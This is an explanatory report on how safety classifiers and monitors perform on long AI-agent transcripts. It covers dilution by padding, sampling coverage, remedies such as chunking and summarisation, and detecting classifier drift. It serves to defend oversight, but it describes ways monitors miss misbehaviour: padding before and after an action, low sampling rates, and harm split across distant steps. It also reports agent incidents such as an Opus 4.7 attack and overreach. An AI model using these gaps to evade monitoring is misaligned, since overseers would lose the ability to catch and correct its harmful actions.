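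On the MonitorBench cases, padding before the misbehaviour raised the reasoning monitor's miss rate from 13% to 37%. Adding the same amount of padding after it as well raised the rate to 68%. Anthropic considers the version with padding on both sides less realistic, because the monitor runs many times during a session and some of those runs come soon after each action. The results come from only 20 transcripts, each tested three times, so the exact percentages are uncertain. They are also not independent confirmation of Martin and Roger's results, because both sets of results come from the same company and dataset.

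Doubling the padding made no difference to the reasoning monitor on Anthropic's own cases. These cases include reckless actions and synthetic transcripts of scheming, which may be easier to spot than an unwanted change to a firewall. Anthropic gives no single unpadded figure for the whole set, so the table can't show how much the first 200,000 tokens of padding lowered recall.

The last row is close to a false positive rate, since nearly all internal traffic is presumably harmless. Even 1% is a lot when the monitor runs many times per session, so a second stage discards 95% of these flags, and researchers read a few dozen of the remaining cases each week. To test this stage, Anthropic hid five transcripts of staged misbehaviour in a day's traffic, and four of them reached the researchers. In two real incidents, an agent accidentally deleted many computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but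 neither reached a researcher, probably because the second stage concentrates on more dangerous kinds of behaviour. Counting only the final alerts would wrongly attribute these misses to the monitor.

Coverage varies a lot with the type of traffic. The monitor in the table checked a 25% sample of exchanges with tool calls from the most common agent software, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. A cheaper monitor, which received only the agent's replies, covered more traffic and passed on whatever it flagged.

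A 25% sample of exchanges can also show actions from earlier exchanges that weren't sampled, because each exchange includes the history before it. If the sampling is random and independent, the monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one of the next ten exchanges that contain a given action. But later exchanges have more text after the action, and text after the misbehaviour sharply lowered recall on MonitorBench.

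When a monitor reads only 0.2% of traffic, coverage matters more than accuracy. ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that analysed Anthropic's August risk report, concludes that all the cybersecurity incidents occurred in traffic sampled at this rate. The attack in the Opus 4.7 transcript took about 150 actions. With independent sampling, the chance that the monitor would read at least one of them as it happened is about 26%. Since it flags about half of the attack actions it reads, the chance of an alarm is about 14%, and a perfect classifier could have raised that only to about 26%.

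Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents. In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an outside review of that section of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the review does not separately measure the monitoring's error rates. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

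There is less evidence from Google's deployed systems. The study behind the probes now running on Gemini traffic gives results on test sets. Google also took part, with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but the assessment focused more on the risk from agents inside the companies than on the accuracy of the companies' classifiers.

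### Why do these records rarely isolate length or format?

A company usually doesn't know how many harmful transcripts its classifier missed, because reviewers mostly read flagged cases, which can reveal false alarms but not misses. Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts may still leave the number of misses very uncertain. Suppose a classifier finds 80 harmful transcripts in a million, and reviewers then read 3,000 random unflagged ones without finding any harm. At 95% confidence, up to about 0.1% of the unflagged transcripts, or about 1,000, could still be harmful. The classifier could therefore have caught anywhere from 7% to 100% of the harmful transcripts. Separate estimates for each transcript length would be even less certain.

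Human review doesn't always produce correct labels. When Anthropic's monitors flagged flawed training environments, reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. If reviewers make this mistake more often with long transcripts, which take more effort to read, a classifier will seem to raise more false alarms on them than it does.

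Longer sessions probably also involve harder tasks, more tool output and less human attention, all of which could affect both the agent's behaviour and the classifier's accuracy. A simple comparison of short and long sessions can't separate these effects from the effect of length. Published rates may also no longer describe the system in use, because companies change their systems. Anthropic, for example, regularly updates its second-stage filters without measuring the effect on recall.

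Anthropic redacts some of the remaining evidence, leaving out details of weaknesses in its monitoring so that future models won't learn them from public text. This is a good reason to withhold descriptions of particular gaps, but the company could still publish total error counts for each range of transcript lengths.

The most useful figures from live traffic would be, for each length range, the number of transcripts, the share the classifier read, the share it flagged, and the share of flags that reviewers confirmed. Companies would also need to publish how many unflagged transcripts they checked in each range and what they found. Separate figures for sessions that are mostly code or tool output would help show the effect of format.

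Anthropic already has the material for a cleaner test based on a known incident. It could run its monitor on the Opus 4.7 attack with and without the roughly 1,800 actions before it. The attack would be the same in both versions, so a difference in the share of the attack's actions that the monitor flagged would show how much the earlier history affected detection. Anthropic could then repeat the test with an equally long conversation in place of that history, which would help separate the effect of length from that of tool calls and logs.

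## Which changes to classifiers restore accuracy?

Judging a long transcript in short pieces restores most of the recall that guard models lose to dilution. But every extra piece adds a chance of a false alarm, and a classifier that sees one piece at a time can't detect harm that depends on combining distant steps. Other remedies include letting the guard see the whole transcript, retraining it on agent data, and stating its rules more exactly. These also help, though mostly in tests on short transcripts.

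### Cutting the transcript into pieces

After measuring how much recall guard models lose in long inputs, Chen and colleagues tested a simple remedy that needs no retraining:

1. Split the input into consecutive pieces of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words.
2. Run the guard model on each piece separately.
3. Label the whole input unsafe if the guard labels any piece unsafe.

A 100-word harmful passage makes up 0.3% of a 32,768-word input but about 20% of a 512-word chunk, so chunking makes the guard's input much more like the short texts it was trained on. Chunking changes only the input, so it also works for guards that an operator can access only through a company's interface.

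The best piece length depends on the length of the input. At 256 words, six guards did slightly better on the whole input than on pieces of any smaller size. On longer inputs, 128-word pieces worked best on average, except at 32,768 words, where 256-word pieces did. Chen and colleagues therefore tested every setting for each guard at eight input lengths, separately for prompts and replies, and made a table of the settings with the highest F1. In use, the guard first runs on the whole input. If it classifies the input as unsafe, that verdict is final. Otherwise, the software looks up the setting for that length and runs the guard again on the pieces.

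A single fixed setting raised the average score over five test sets from 61.8 to 82.2. The full procedure, which uses the table of settings, reached 83.6, so an operator could probably skip the table and lose very little.

### Where the 22 points come from

The next table shows average results for the six guards, including the attention method discussed later in this section. Two of the sets contain only deliberate evasion attempts, so they measure only recall.

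| Test set | Measure | Guard alone | With chunking | With sharpened attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding test | F1 | 65 | 82 | 76 |
| Padded replies, first set | F1 | 52 | 78 | 71 |
| Padded replies, second set | F1 | 54 | 76 | 69 |
| Evasion attempts, first set | Recall | 74 | 100 | 80 |
| Evasion attempts, second set | Recall | 65 | 81 | 75 |

Chunking raised scores by 21.8 points on average, but the gain varied widely between guards. Two of NVIDIA's NemotronGuard models gained 40 points each. Qwen3Guard gained 1.8 and PolyGuard lost 0.1, because both already scored well on these sets.

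Some of the gain has little to do with dilution, because a guard may start to give readable answers again when its inputs are shorter. The guard YuFeng-XGuard went from 11% to 100% recall on the first evasion set, where 88% of its original answers had been unreadable. That result accounts for most of its 23-point average gain. An operator could get the same benefit with less compute by chunking an input only when the first answer is unreadable.

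Most of chunking's improvement on the padding test seems to come from undoing dilution, because the improvement grows with length. Between 256 and 32,768 words, the guards' F1 fell from 83 to 40 without chunking and from 85 to 79 with it. Chunking also helped with other kinds of filler. Averaged over all lengths, it raised F1 from 47 to 71 in chatbot conversations and from 68 to 80 in source code, the closest of these to a coding transcript.

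At the longest length, the procedure processes 2.9 times as many tokens as a single pass. It runs the guard once on the whole text and once on each piece, presumably repeating the guard's instructions with each piece.

### 196 chances of a false alarm

In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues logged, the history at the median step was roughly 100,000 words long. A transcript of that length splits into 196 pieces of up to 512 words. If the guard wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pieces, and its errors were independent across pieces, it would flag 86% of harmless transcripts of this length.

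Chen and colleagues measured how false alarms grow with the number of 512-word pieces:

| Pieces | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 8 | 22% |
| 32 | 30% |
| 64 | 35% |

These rates rise much more slowly than they would if each piece raised false alarms independently. In that case, a guard with a 14% false alarm rate per piece would flag almost every input of 64 pieces. The rates probably rise slowly because only one or two pieces contain the harmless test sample, which often comes from a benchmark of innocent questions that sound dangerous. The rest contain Wikipedia text that guard models had already screened. Between 32 and 64 pieces, each additional piece raised an alarm in about 0.24% of the inputs that had none so far. If that rate continued, the guard would flag about 53% of harmless inputs with 196 pieces.

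This extrapolation is rough and may well be too low for the unscreened logs and web pages in agent transcripts. Smaller pieces cause more false alarms. With 64-word pieces, the guards flagged 75% of harmless 32,768-word inputs.

With the recommended settings, the false positive rate on the padding test still rose from 17% to 29%. Chen and colleagues describe the increase as a controlled trade-off, and F1 improved. But more than half of the inputs in this test are harmful, unlike in live traffic.

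A developer could raise the threshold for flagging each piece, calibrating it on complete harmless transcripts, or send flagged pieces to a stronger classifier. Chunking means the second option takes little compute, because the stronger classifier reads only the flagged 512 words instead of all 100,000. Chen and colleagues did not test either option.

### Harm that no piece contains

Since the pieces don't overlap, a boundary can split a harmful passage. With 512-word pieces, a 200-word passage at a random position has about a 39% chance of being split, though the guard may still detect the larger part. Overlapping the pieces by 200 words would keep every 200-word passage whole in at least one piece, but would raise the number of pieces from 196 to 320.

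Overlap doesn't help when the harm depends on steps that are far apart, such as reading an access token in piece 20 and writing it to a public log in piece 150. A guard that reads only piece 150 can't identify the string as a secret. Taking the highest score over the pieces, which flags the transcript if any piece is unsafe, fails here for the same reason as in the example of the clinic's test results.

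Judging every pair of pieces would bring the two steps together, but 196 pieces make 19,110 pairs. Judging them all would be slow, add thousands of chances for a false alarm, and still miss harm that depends on three pieces.

### Summaries and what they lose

Another approach is to shorten the transcript so that a single reader can still judge all of it. In 2025, Anthropic described an early version called hierarchical summarisation, for monitoring models that operate a computer. A language model summarises each interaction, and then summarises the summaries. The final reader gets a short account of many interactions and can notice a pattern that no single one reveals.

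A summary helps only if it keeps the details that matter, and the model that writes it may fail to identify them. "The agent adjusted the network settings" is a fair summary of an ordinary administrative session, but it is useless to a classifier if one of the adjustments switched off a firewall. Details can also be lost at each level of summarization. If each level keeps a given detail 90% of the time, two levels keep it 81% of the time. If the harm depends on two such details, and they are lost independently, both survive only 66% of the time.

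Summaries written during the run can also omit details that become important later. For example, a summary written at step 12 may leave out a file name that matters only at step 60.

*TRACE* describes a design that compresses the evidence but doesn't rely on the compressed version alone. It uses two copies of a language model. The first, the compressor, reads the whole transcript followed by 16 extra learned tokens. Attention at those 16 positions can draw on any part of the transcript, and the model's outputs there are 16 vectors. The second copy, the reader, then processes the full transcript followed by these vectors and computes

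probability of unsafe = σ(w·h)

where h is the reader's output at the last position and w is a learned weight vector. Training changes w, the 16 tokens and some small additional matrices in the compressor, and leaves the rest of both models as they were. Because the only training signal is whether the final label is right, the compressor learns to keep whatever helps to predict harm.

The design doesn't rely on a written summary to carry evidence, and the reader can still use details that the vectors lost. It also places the condensed evidence next to where the reader gives its verdict. Reminders do something similar for prompted classifiers.

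A Qwen3-8B model with this design reached 91.6% accuracy on ASSEBench, a set of 2,293 labelled agent records, compared with 80.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. On R-Judge, a benchmark with shorter records, the difference was only 1 point. With two older Qwen models, ordinary fine-tuning was better on R-Judge by 7 and 10 points. The paper's claim that the design is the most accurate on every model therefore holds only for the four models in its main comparison.

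The length test used 200 long documents from a chat-safety benchmark, with their paragraphs sorted so that the most relevant came first. As the context grew to more than 8,000 words, the compressed design's safety rate fell from about 79% to 76%. A monitor that kept a running text memory of 512 tokens fell from 78% to 55%, and the fine-tuned model fell below 50%. This suggests that compressing everything at the end works better than keeping a running memory. But the paper gives no false positive rate for this test, and because the paragraphs were sorted, the monitors didn't have to find scattered evidence as they would in a real session.

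Ordinary fine-tuning is a fairer comparison for this method than the paper's ablation (a test that removes one component). Accuracy on R-Judge fell from 93% to 48% without the 16 vectors, but the compressor that produces them contains nearly all the weights that training changed. Removing its output therefore leaves a model with almost no training for the task.

Peak memory use was about twice that of the fine-tuned model. The researchers capped all transcripts at 32,000 tokens, and both copies still read the full transcript with ordinary attention, so dilution could return in longer transcripts.

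Some of the errors were unrelated to transcript length. In one short transcript, an agent raised the speed of an assembly line from 5 to 8 at the user's request without checking whether this was safe. The classifier passed this transcript, although the benchmark labels it unsafe. The classifier also flagged an agent that had only read a malicious file and correctly warned the user about it.

### Sharpening attention

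Attention-head sharpening leaves the input whole and changes how the guard reads it. Chen and colleagues take the heads that most consistently favour harmful text, and divide their scores by a number τ below 1 before the softmax:

weight of token i = exp(eᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(eₖ/τ)

Suppose one token scores 3 points higher than each of 10,000 filler tokens, which normally gives it about 0.2% of the attention weight. Setting τ = 0.5 doubles the gap to 6 points and raises the weight to 3.9%. Unlike the experiment that boosted attention to a known harmful sample, this method doesn't require knowing where the harmful text is, but it does rely on the selected heads already giving that text higher scores.

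A fixed τ doesn't remove dilution, however. With 100,000 filler tokens, the weight in the example falls back to 0.4%. Gollapudi and colleagues avoided this in their retrieval model by increasing the sharpening with input size.

Sharpening gained 12.6 points on average over the five test sets, a little over half as much as chunking. The difference was larger on the longest inputs, at 32,768 words, where the best sharpening setting raised the average F1 from 40 to 56 and chunking with the best piece length raised it to 78. A smaller gain from sharpening is roughly what one would expect, since much of the damage from filler seems to happen outside the selected heads.

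Sharpening processes at most 1.8 times as many tokens as a single reading, and it raised the false positive rate on the padding test only from 17% to 22%. It also keeps distant steps in the same input, so in principle it could help detect harm that depends on several of them, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on harm that appears in one place. Sharpening requires access to the guard's internal computation, which rules out most commercial classifiers.

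### Training guards on agent data

Chat guards also miss unsafe behaviour in short agent transcripts, which dilution doesn't explain. The obvious remedy is to train them on such transcripts, and the main question is whether the improvement carries over to data from other sources.

*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a guard of the same name, trained on synthetic transcripts. For each transcript, the team sampled a source of risk, a type of failure and a resulting harm. A planning model then built a task around them, and other programs generated the conversation and tool results. The team produced more than 100,000 transcripts, kept about half after quality checks, and fine-tuned three general models on those.

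Accuracy rose by 28 to 38 points on an early, 500-transcript version of ATBench, which came from the same generating process but used different tools. The gains were smaller, about 20 to 26 points, on two benchmarks from other sources, R-Judge and the safety part of ASSEBench.

Later results are much less favourable. The smallest AgentDoG model scored 92.8% on the early version of ATBench, 31 points above its base model. On the later version, which has 1,000 transcripts, Li and colleagues measured 64.0%, 11 points above the base model. The later version probably contains harder cases, but a drop this large also suggests that the guard had learned patterns specific to the early one.

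TS-Guard, the guard model in *ToolSafe*, judges each tool call before the agent makes it. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning on 2,193 labelled steps. The reward depended on its judgments of whether the user's request was harmful, whether the action followed planted instructions, and whether the action was safe. On new domains from a benchmark that also supplied training data, TS-Guard reached 95.0% accuracy, 29 points above the next-best model tested. It led by 12 points on steps from AgentDojo and 3 points on steps from AgentHarm, neither of which supplied training data.

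*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to stop a guard from treating certain tools as a sign of danger. Its data generator creates a transcript with one unsafe action at a known step. It then keeps everything before that step and writes two safe continuations, one where the agent declines the action and one where it finds a safe alternative. It also writes a harmless session with the same tools. The guard therefore can't judge a step by the tool or the earlier history alone. Adding the harmless sessions raised F1 on the AgentHarm steps from 69 to 75.

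Zheng and colleagues also compared these guards on the same five test sets. The table shows accuracy in percent. AgentDoG and StepGuard both started from Qwen3-4B.

| Test set | Qwen3-4B | AgentDoG 4B | StepGuard | TS-Guard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 57.0 | 61.9 | 71.2 | 56.6 | 47.9 |
| R-Judge | 70.0 | 88.7 | 89.2 | 78.6 | 48.4 |
| ASSEBench, security part | 84.6 | 71.7 | 88.6 | 79.2 | 43.3 |
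| AgentDojo steps | 86.6 | 53.7 | 95.7 | 91.7 | 73.0 |
| AgentHarm steps | 72.1 | 51.2 | 73.8 | 76.2 | 82.2 |

StepGuard's generator follows ATBench's risk categories, so the other four sets are a better test of transfer. On those four, StepGuard scored 1.7 to 19.2 points higher than its base model. AgentDoG did worse than its base model on three of the five sets. It was trained to judge whole transcripts, which may partly explain its poor results on single steps. Llama Guard 3, a chat guard, was the most accurate model on the AgentHarm steps, probably because many of them follow openly harmful requests that its rules cover.

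In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained a guard on only two of ATBench's eight sources of risk. Its accuracy on the other six was 74.9%, compared with 49.6% for the base model and 76.8% for a guard trained on all eight. The guard evidently learned something that applies beyond the two risks it was trained on. However, the experiment doesn't test how well the guard handles data from a different source, because the training data followed the benchmark's own categories.

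False alarms remain a serious problem. After fine-tuning, StepGuard was right on 91.1% of unsafe examples but only 69.3% of safe ones. It was then trained with reinforcement learning that gives more weight to whichever group currently has the lower accuracy. This raised accuracy on safe examples to 78.4% but lowered it on unsafe ones to 86.4%. The final guard still flags more than a fifth of safe examples. When it supervised an agent on AgentHarm's harmless tasks, the agent's completion rate fell from 70.9% to 52.8%.

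These tests also provide little evidence about the effect of length. R-Judge's records average a few turns and ATBench's transcripts about nine, so a guard that does well on them could still lose recall after hundreds of steps.

### Stating where a rule ends

Some errors occur because the operator's rule is ambiguous. For example, a rule against permanently deleting data doesn't specify whether moving a file to the trash counts, so a classifier can misclassify that action.

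*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) measured how much it helps to spell out what a rule covers. The study focuses mainly on decision models, which output only a probability for each question they are asked about a text. Each model received a single proposed tool call and a set of rules. Each rule had a one-sentence definition, and in one of the two conditions it also had examples of what it covers and what it doesn't.

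For one of these models, Jev 1.14, recall on hazardous properties rose from 89.3% to 98.2%. It would have interrupted 12 of 252 harmless actions (4.8%), down from 77 (30.6%). Changing a threshold can't reduce both missed hazards and false positives. Recall rose for all 23 models in the comparison, by 5.5 to 26.1 points, and false positives fell for 21 of them.

The strongest models did about as well when general descriptions replaced the names of commands and tools in the examples, so they weren't just matching strings. The improvement also held on 16 new development scenarios, where Jev's recall rose from 84.6% to 95.6% and the number of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 15 to 4 out of 60.

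The labels followed a detailed rulebook, which was also given to the models that wrote the examples. Some of the "errors" classifiers made with the short definitions may therefore have been reasonable readings of a vague rule. This makes the study weaker evidence that the classifiers became better at recognising danger, but it is still good evidence for writing down a rule's boundaries, since an operator also wants a classifier to apply the rule as intended. Beno's company is building a product on this method, but has released the data and rule texts.

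Even a 4.8% rate is high for an agent that makes many calls. If the calls were independent, a harmless session of 25 calls would have about a 70% chance of being interrupted at least once. The rate on ordinary work may be lower, because the dataset includes many harmless actions designed to look hazardous.

All the tool calls were synthetic, and three quarters were smaller than a kilobyte. For the 20 that exceeded 16 kilobytes, Beno also tried keeping only the first 16 kilobytes, and recall fell by 9 to 39 points on 19 of 21 models. The sample is small, but the drop makes sense because a classifier can't find evidence that the software has cut off, even with better rules.

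### Targets, costs and gaps

| Remedy | What it targets | Main cost | Untested conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | Dilution of harm in one place | Up to 2.9 times the tokens; more false alarms with each piece | Real agent transcripts; unscreened logs |
| Text summaries | Length, and harm spread over many steps | Extra model calls; lost details | How often a decisive detail survives several levels of summary |
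| Compressed evidence beside the full transcript | Scattered evidence | Retraining; about twice the memory | Transcripts over 32,000 tokens; false alarms as length grows |
| Attention-head sharpening | Dilution inside the guard | Up to 1.8 times the tokens; access to the model's internals | Real agent transcripts; harm that depends on several steps |
| Training on agent data | Unfamiliar formats and kinds of harm | Large labelled datasets; many false alarms | Sessions with hundreds of steps; live traffic |
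| Explicit policy boundaries | Vague rules | Writing and maintaining the examples; longer instructions | Whole transcripts; real tool calls |

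## How can an operator tell that a live classifier has stopped working?

The most reliable check is to keep running the classifier on transcripts whose correct labels the operator already knows. Statistics from ordinary traffic, such as transcript lengths and alarm rates, are easier and faster to collect. They can show that something has changed, but not whether the classifier is making more mistakes.

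Live transcripts arrive without labels. A user may complain if a classifier wrongly stops a harmless session, but nothing alerts the operator when it misses a harmful one, which looks the same in the logs as the harmless sessions around it. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) points out that the share of traffic a classifier blocks can't reveal missed harm, because the missed cases are in the traffic it lets through.

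Suppose one session in 10,000 is harmful and recall falls from 80% to 40%. Among 100,000 sessions, the classifier now catches four harmful ones instead of eight. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 100 harmless ones, and that number varies by about 10 in either direction by chance, so an operator could not detect the drop in recall from the total number of flags.

### Has the traffic changed?

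The simplest checks don't need a model. An operator can count the tokens in each transcript, calculate the share that comes from tools, and compare both figures with the data the developer used to test the classifier. If the tests stopped at 32,000 tokens and 60% of live sessions are longer, the tests did not measure the classifier's accuracy on sessions as long as most of the live ones. The comparison can reveal this gap even if the traffic has not changed for a year.

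To detect a change over time, an operator can use a two-sample test, which measures how unlikely it is that two samples came from the same source. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works on a single number per transcript, such as its length:

D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of a sample with a value of at most x. If 90% of the reference transcripts have at most 200,000 tokens, but only 70% of this week's do, D is at least 0.20. With 100 transcripts in each sample, a D above about 0.19 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Gretton and colleagues proposed a test in 2012 for data with many dimensions, which checks whether pairs within each sample are more alike than pairs across the two. Rabanser and colleagues found in 2019 that how well such tests work depends strongly on the type of shift and on how the data is represented.

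The reference sample should come from earlier live traffic. Agent transcripts differ so much from a chat guard's training data that a test comparing the two would raise an alarm every day.

### Distance to the nearest training example

A finer check measures how far each transcript is from the nearest training example. *ToolSafe* reports such a comparison for its guard model, TS-Guard, to rule out leakage of test data into training. The paper converts each user request and the accompanying tool descriptions into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. It then finds the most similar training example for each test example, scoring similarity on a scale where 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction.

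The training data came from two sources, and the table shows the average similarity to the closer one. The false positive rates are calculated from the published accuracy, recall and number of steps.

| Test set | Similarity to nearest training example | Accuracy | Unsafe recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0.75 | 91.7% | 89.5% | 7% |
| Agent Security Bench, new domains | 0.78 | 95.0% | 93.9% | 4% |
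| AgentHarm | 0.78 | 84.8% | 97.0% | 46% |

Of the three test sets, AgentHarm is the most similar to the training data by a small margin, but TS-Guard is least accurate on it because it flags nearly half of the safe steps. It is much more accurate on AgentDojo, the least similar set. Three test sets are too few to show that similarity and accuracy are unrelated, but an operator who relied on similarity here would have worried about the wrong test set. No test example reached a similarity of 0.9 to either training source, so an alarm that goes off below 0.9 would have gone off for every step, including the large majority that TS-Guard judged correctly.

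The embeddings also leave out most of what matters in a long session. Two sessions with the same request and tools get the same similarity score, even if one contains 500 more steps and a destructive command. An operator could embed each step separately, but would then have to combine many distances into one.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) does this with the activations of an agent in simulated customer service, to find runs that failed without an error message. It uses successful runs as the reference and scores each new run by its most unusual step. As with probes that take a maximum, a long run can look unusual just because it is long. Most of the steps labelled as faulty were also near the end, so a simple rule based on position could often pick them out. Before trusting a distance alarm, an operator should check that it beats a rule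 that uses only length and position.

General-purpose embeddings may also miss what makes an agent's behaviour wrong. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports that standard anomaly detection on such embeddings was insufficient for agent trajectories because it did not capture the context and structure of a valid plan.

### Drift without errors, and errors without drift

An accident in one experiment shows that a drift alarm can respond to harmless text. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, fed four classifiers 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a different kind. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compared each classifier's latest scores with its first ones. In one condition, the later prompts were long texts with a harmful passage inside, but the software cut every text off after 1,000 characters, so 200 of the 300 contained only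 harmless material. The test raised an alarm in every run, typically within 25 to 50 prompts of the change. Leong concludes that in this condition the test detected the surrounding text, not the harmful passage.

Errors can also increase without visible drift, partly because harm is rare. Suppose harmful sessions rise from 0.01% to 0.1% of traffic and the classifier misses all the new ones. The new sessions can change F(x) by at most 0.0009 at any point. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would need about 4.6 million transcripts in each sample to detect a change that small at the 5% level.

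The rules can change too. If a company bans its agents from editing production settings starting on Monday, an edit that was acceptable on Friday becomes a violation when an agent makes it on Monday. The transcripts look the same, so no test on them alone can detect that a classifier that still applies the old rules is now wrong.

*DriftGuard* (2026) recommends monitoring the harm-related part of the traffic as well as the whole. This helps when harmful sessions are rare. If one in 10,000 sessions is harmful, and all the harmful ones are among the 1% that handle passwords or access keys, then one in 100 sessions in that group is harmful. However, the operator has to know in advance where the harm will be, and new kinds of harm may appear elsewhere.

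### Changes in scores and alarm rates

The classifier's scores summarise how harmful each transcript seems, so they are often more informative than the raw inputs. In Leong's main experiment, the score test raised an alarm in all 800 runs, but in 68 of them the alarm came before the traffic had changed. With a window of 100 scores, valid alarms came an average of about 40 prompts after the change. The change was easy to detect because most of the later prompts were harmful and the earlier ones were not.

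Sandoval and Topcu introduced new traffic more gradually. They mixed ten categories of harm, one at a time, into ordinary prompts and replies that Llama Guard 3 was judging, and raised each category's share from zero to 30%. Their monitor uses probes on the guard's activations to estimate how often the guard's verdicts are wrong. It raised an alarm in all 100 runs, but only when the new category made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. A plain test on the guard's scores also raised an alarm in every run, at 13.4%. On 90 harmless streams, the plain test raised no false alarms and the probe monitor raised 14. Both methods need a far larger share of harmful traffic than a coding service is likely to have, and both were tested only on short, single-turn data.

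Score tests also raise false alarms when harmless traffic varies. When Leong set a threshold on one kind of harmless prompt and then added code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a representative sample lowered the rate to 2.6%.

Leong suggests updating the reference sample as harmless traffic changes. But if the classifier fails gradually, the updated sample can come to include the failure and so hide it. In a further experiment, Sandoval and Topcu updated the reference after each new category of harm. In two of five sequences, a later category then raised no alarm. An operator can avoid this by keeping a fixed reference alongside the updated one.

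Operators should split alarm rates by transcript length. Suppose a classifier flags 0.3% of short transcripts and 0.1% of long ones, and the share of long transcripts rises from 20% to 60%. The overall alarm rate falls from 0.26% to 0.18%, even though the rate for each group stays the same.

### Unreadable verdicts

The share of answers without a readable verdict is the easiest signal to interpret, but the software may not record it. Leong found that some reasoning models used up their token allowance before writing an answer, and the software replaced the empty answer with a default score. With an allowance of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave no valid scores on 100 inputs.

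In an earlier screening, the default was the highest risk score, so a fault made 12 of 31 models appear to rate every input as dangerous. If the default had been "safe", the same fault would have looked like a period with no dangerous inputs.

Verdicts can also go missing more often on the inputs that matter most. o3 needed an allowance of about 46 tokens to give valid answers half the time on simple harmless prompts, and about 117 on a set of harmful prompts with extra text attached. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of harmfulness and length. An operator should therefore count missing verdicts as failures and track them separately for each range of lengths.

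### What disagreement reveals

When two classifiers disagree about a transcript, at least one is wrong. For long transcripts, an operator can usefully compare a guard's verdict on the whole with its verdicts on short pieces. If the guard flags a piece but not the whole, the harm may be too diluted for it to detect in the whole transcript, or the piece may look bad out of context. If it flags the whole but none of the pieces, the harm may depend on several steps. Piecewise checks produce more false alarms as transcripts grow, so the operator should compare the disagreement rate with earlier rates for transcripts of the same length and have people review some of the disagreements.

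Disagreement can even give an estimate of how much both methods miss. Suppose that, after human review, whole-transcript verdicts turn out to have caught 60 harmful sessions, piecewise verdicts 80, and both methods 48 of the same ones. If the methods make their mistakes independently, the total number of harmful sessions is about

60 × 80 / 48 = 100

Together the two methods found 60 + 80 − 48 = 92 harmful sessions, so about eight of the estimated 100 remain. But if another 50 sessions contained a kind of harm that neither method can recognise, the estimate would still be 100. Two readings by the same guard share its training data and rules, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent and the estimate is probably too low.

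### Why high confidence is no reassurance

A classifier's confidence can stay high after it stops working, so it may not alert an operator to the failure. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, a study listed at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from their embeddings. They then distorted the embeddings to imitate an update of the language model that produces them. AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, which is chance level. Average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 80%. Other figures in the paper imply a share nearer 80%, because 38.4% of all test comments received confident wrong labels and accuracy was 51.7%.

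This kind of classifier can be wrong and still have high confidence. Like a simple activation probe, it computes a weighted sum, w·z + b for an embedding z, and passes it through the sigmoid function σ. The further the sum is from zero, in either direction, the higher the confidence. Noise in z can push the sum from well above zero to well below it, which reverses the verdict without lowering the confidence. Confidence depends only on the distance from the boundary between the labels, so it doesn't show whether the input is unfamiliar.

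The size of the effect is less trustworthy than the mechanism. The abstract describes the distortion as a turn of about 1°, but by the paper's formula, random noise of that strength turns an 896-dimensional embedding by about 30°. Another distortion moved every embedding by the same amount in the same direction, which should barely affect how a linear classifier ranks the comments, yet the paper reports a similar collapse. The comments were also short, and the noise was artificial. Still, the advice to retest a classifier whenever the model beneath it changes is sound, and it applies directly to activation probes.

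Sandoval and Topcu trained two probes to find wrong verdicts by Llama Guard 3, one on the model's activations and the other on only its confidence score. On one dataset, the activation probe found 70% of the harmful items that the guard had passed, and the confidence probe found 22%. They explain that the guard labeled the items it missed "safe" with high confidence. Sending only low-confidence transcripts to reviewers would therefore leave most of the misses unread.

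### Planted test cases

A planted case is a transcript that the operator knows to be harmful and passes through the live system. It measures recall directly. If the classifier catches 60 of 100 planted cases, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.096

so recall on cases of this kind is between about 50% and 70%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

Testing the classifier on the same cases each time makes changes easier to detect. If it catches 60 of 100 cases in one month and 50 of 100 different cases in the next, the drop could easily be due to chance. But suppose the cases are the same, and the classifier now misses 12 that it used to catch and catches two that it used to miss. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

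The operator can also find out what has changed by putting one copy of each case into an old harmless session and another into a recent one. If the classifier still catches the first copy but misses the second, a change in the traffic is the likely cause. If it now misses both, the operator should look for a change in the classifier or its software.

Planted cases measure recall only on the kinds of harm that somebody thought of. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of openly malicious commands but only 30% of ordinary-looking actions that the user never authorised, and real harm is split evenly between the two. If the planted cases are all malicious commands, they show a recall of 90%, but real recall is 60%. If the classifier stopped catching unauthorised actions altogether, real recall would fall to 45% and the planted result would not change. Anthropic's auto mode missed real overreach three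 times as often as generated attacks, which suggests that such a gap is realistic.

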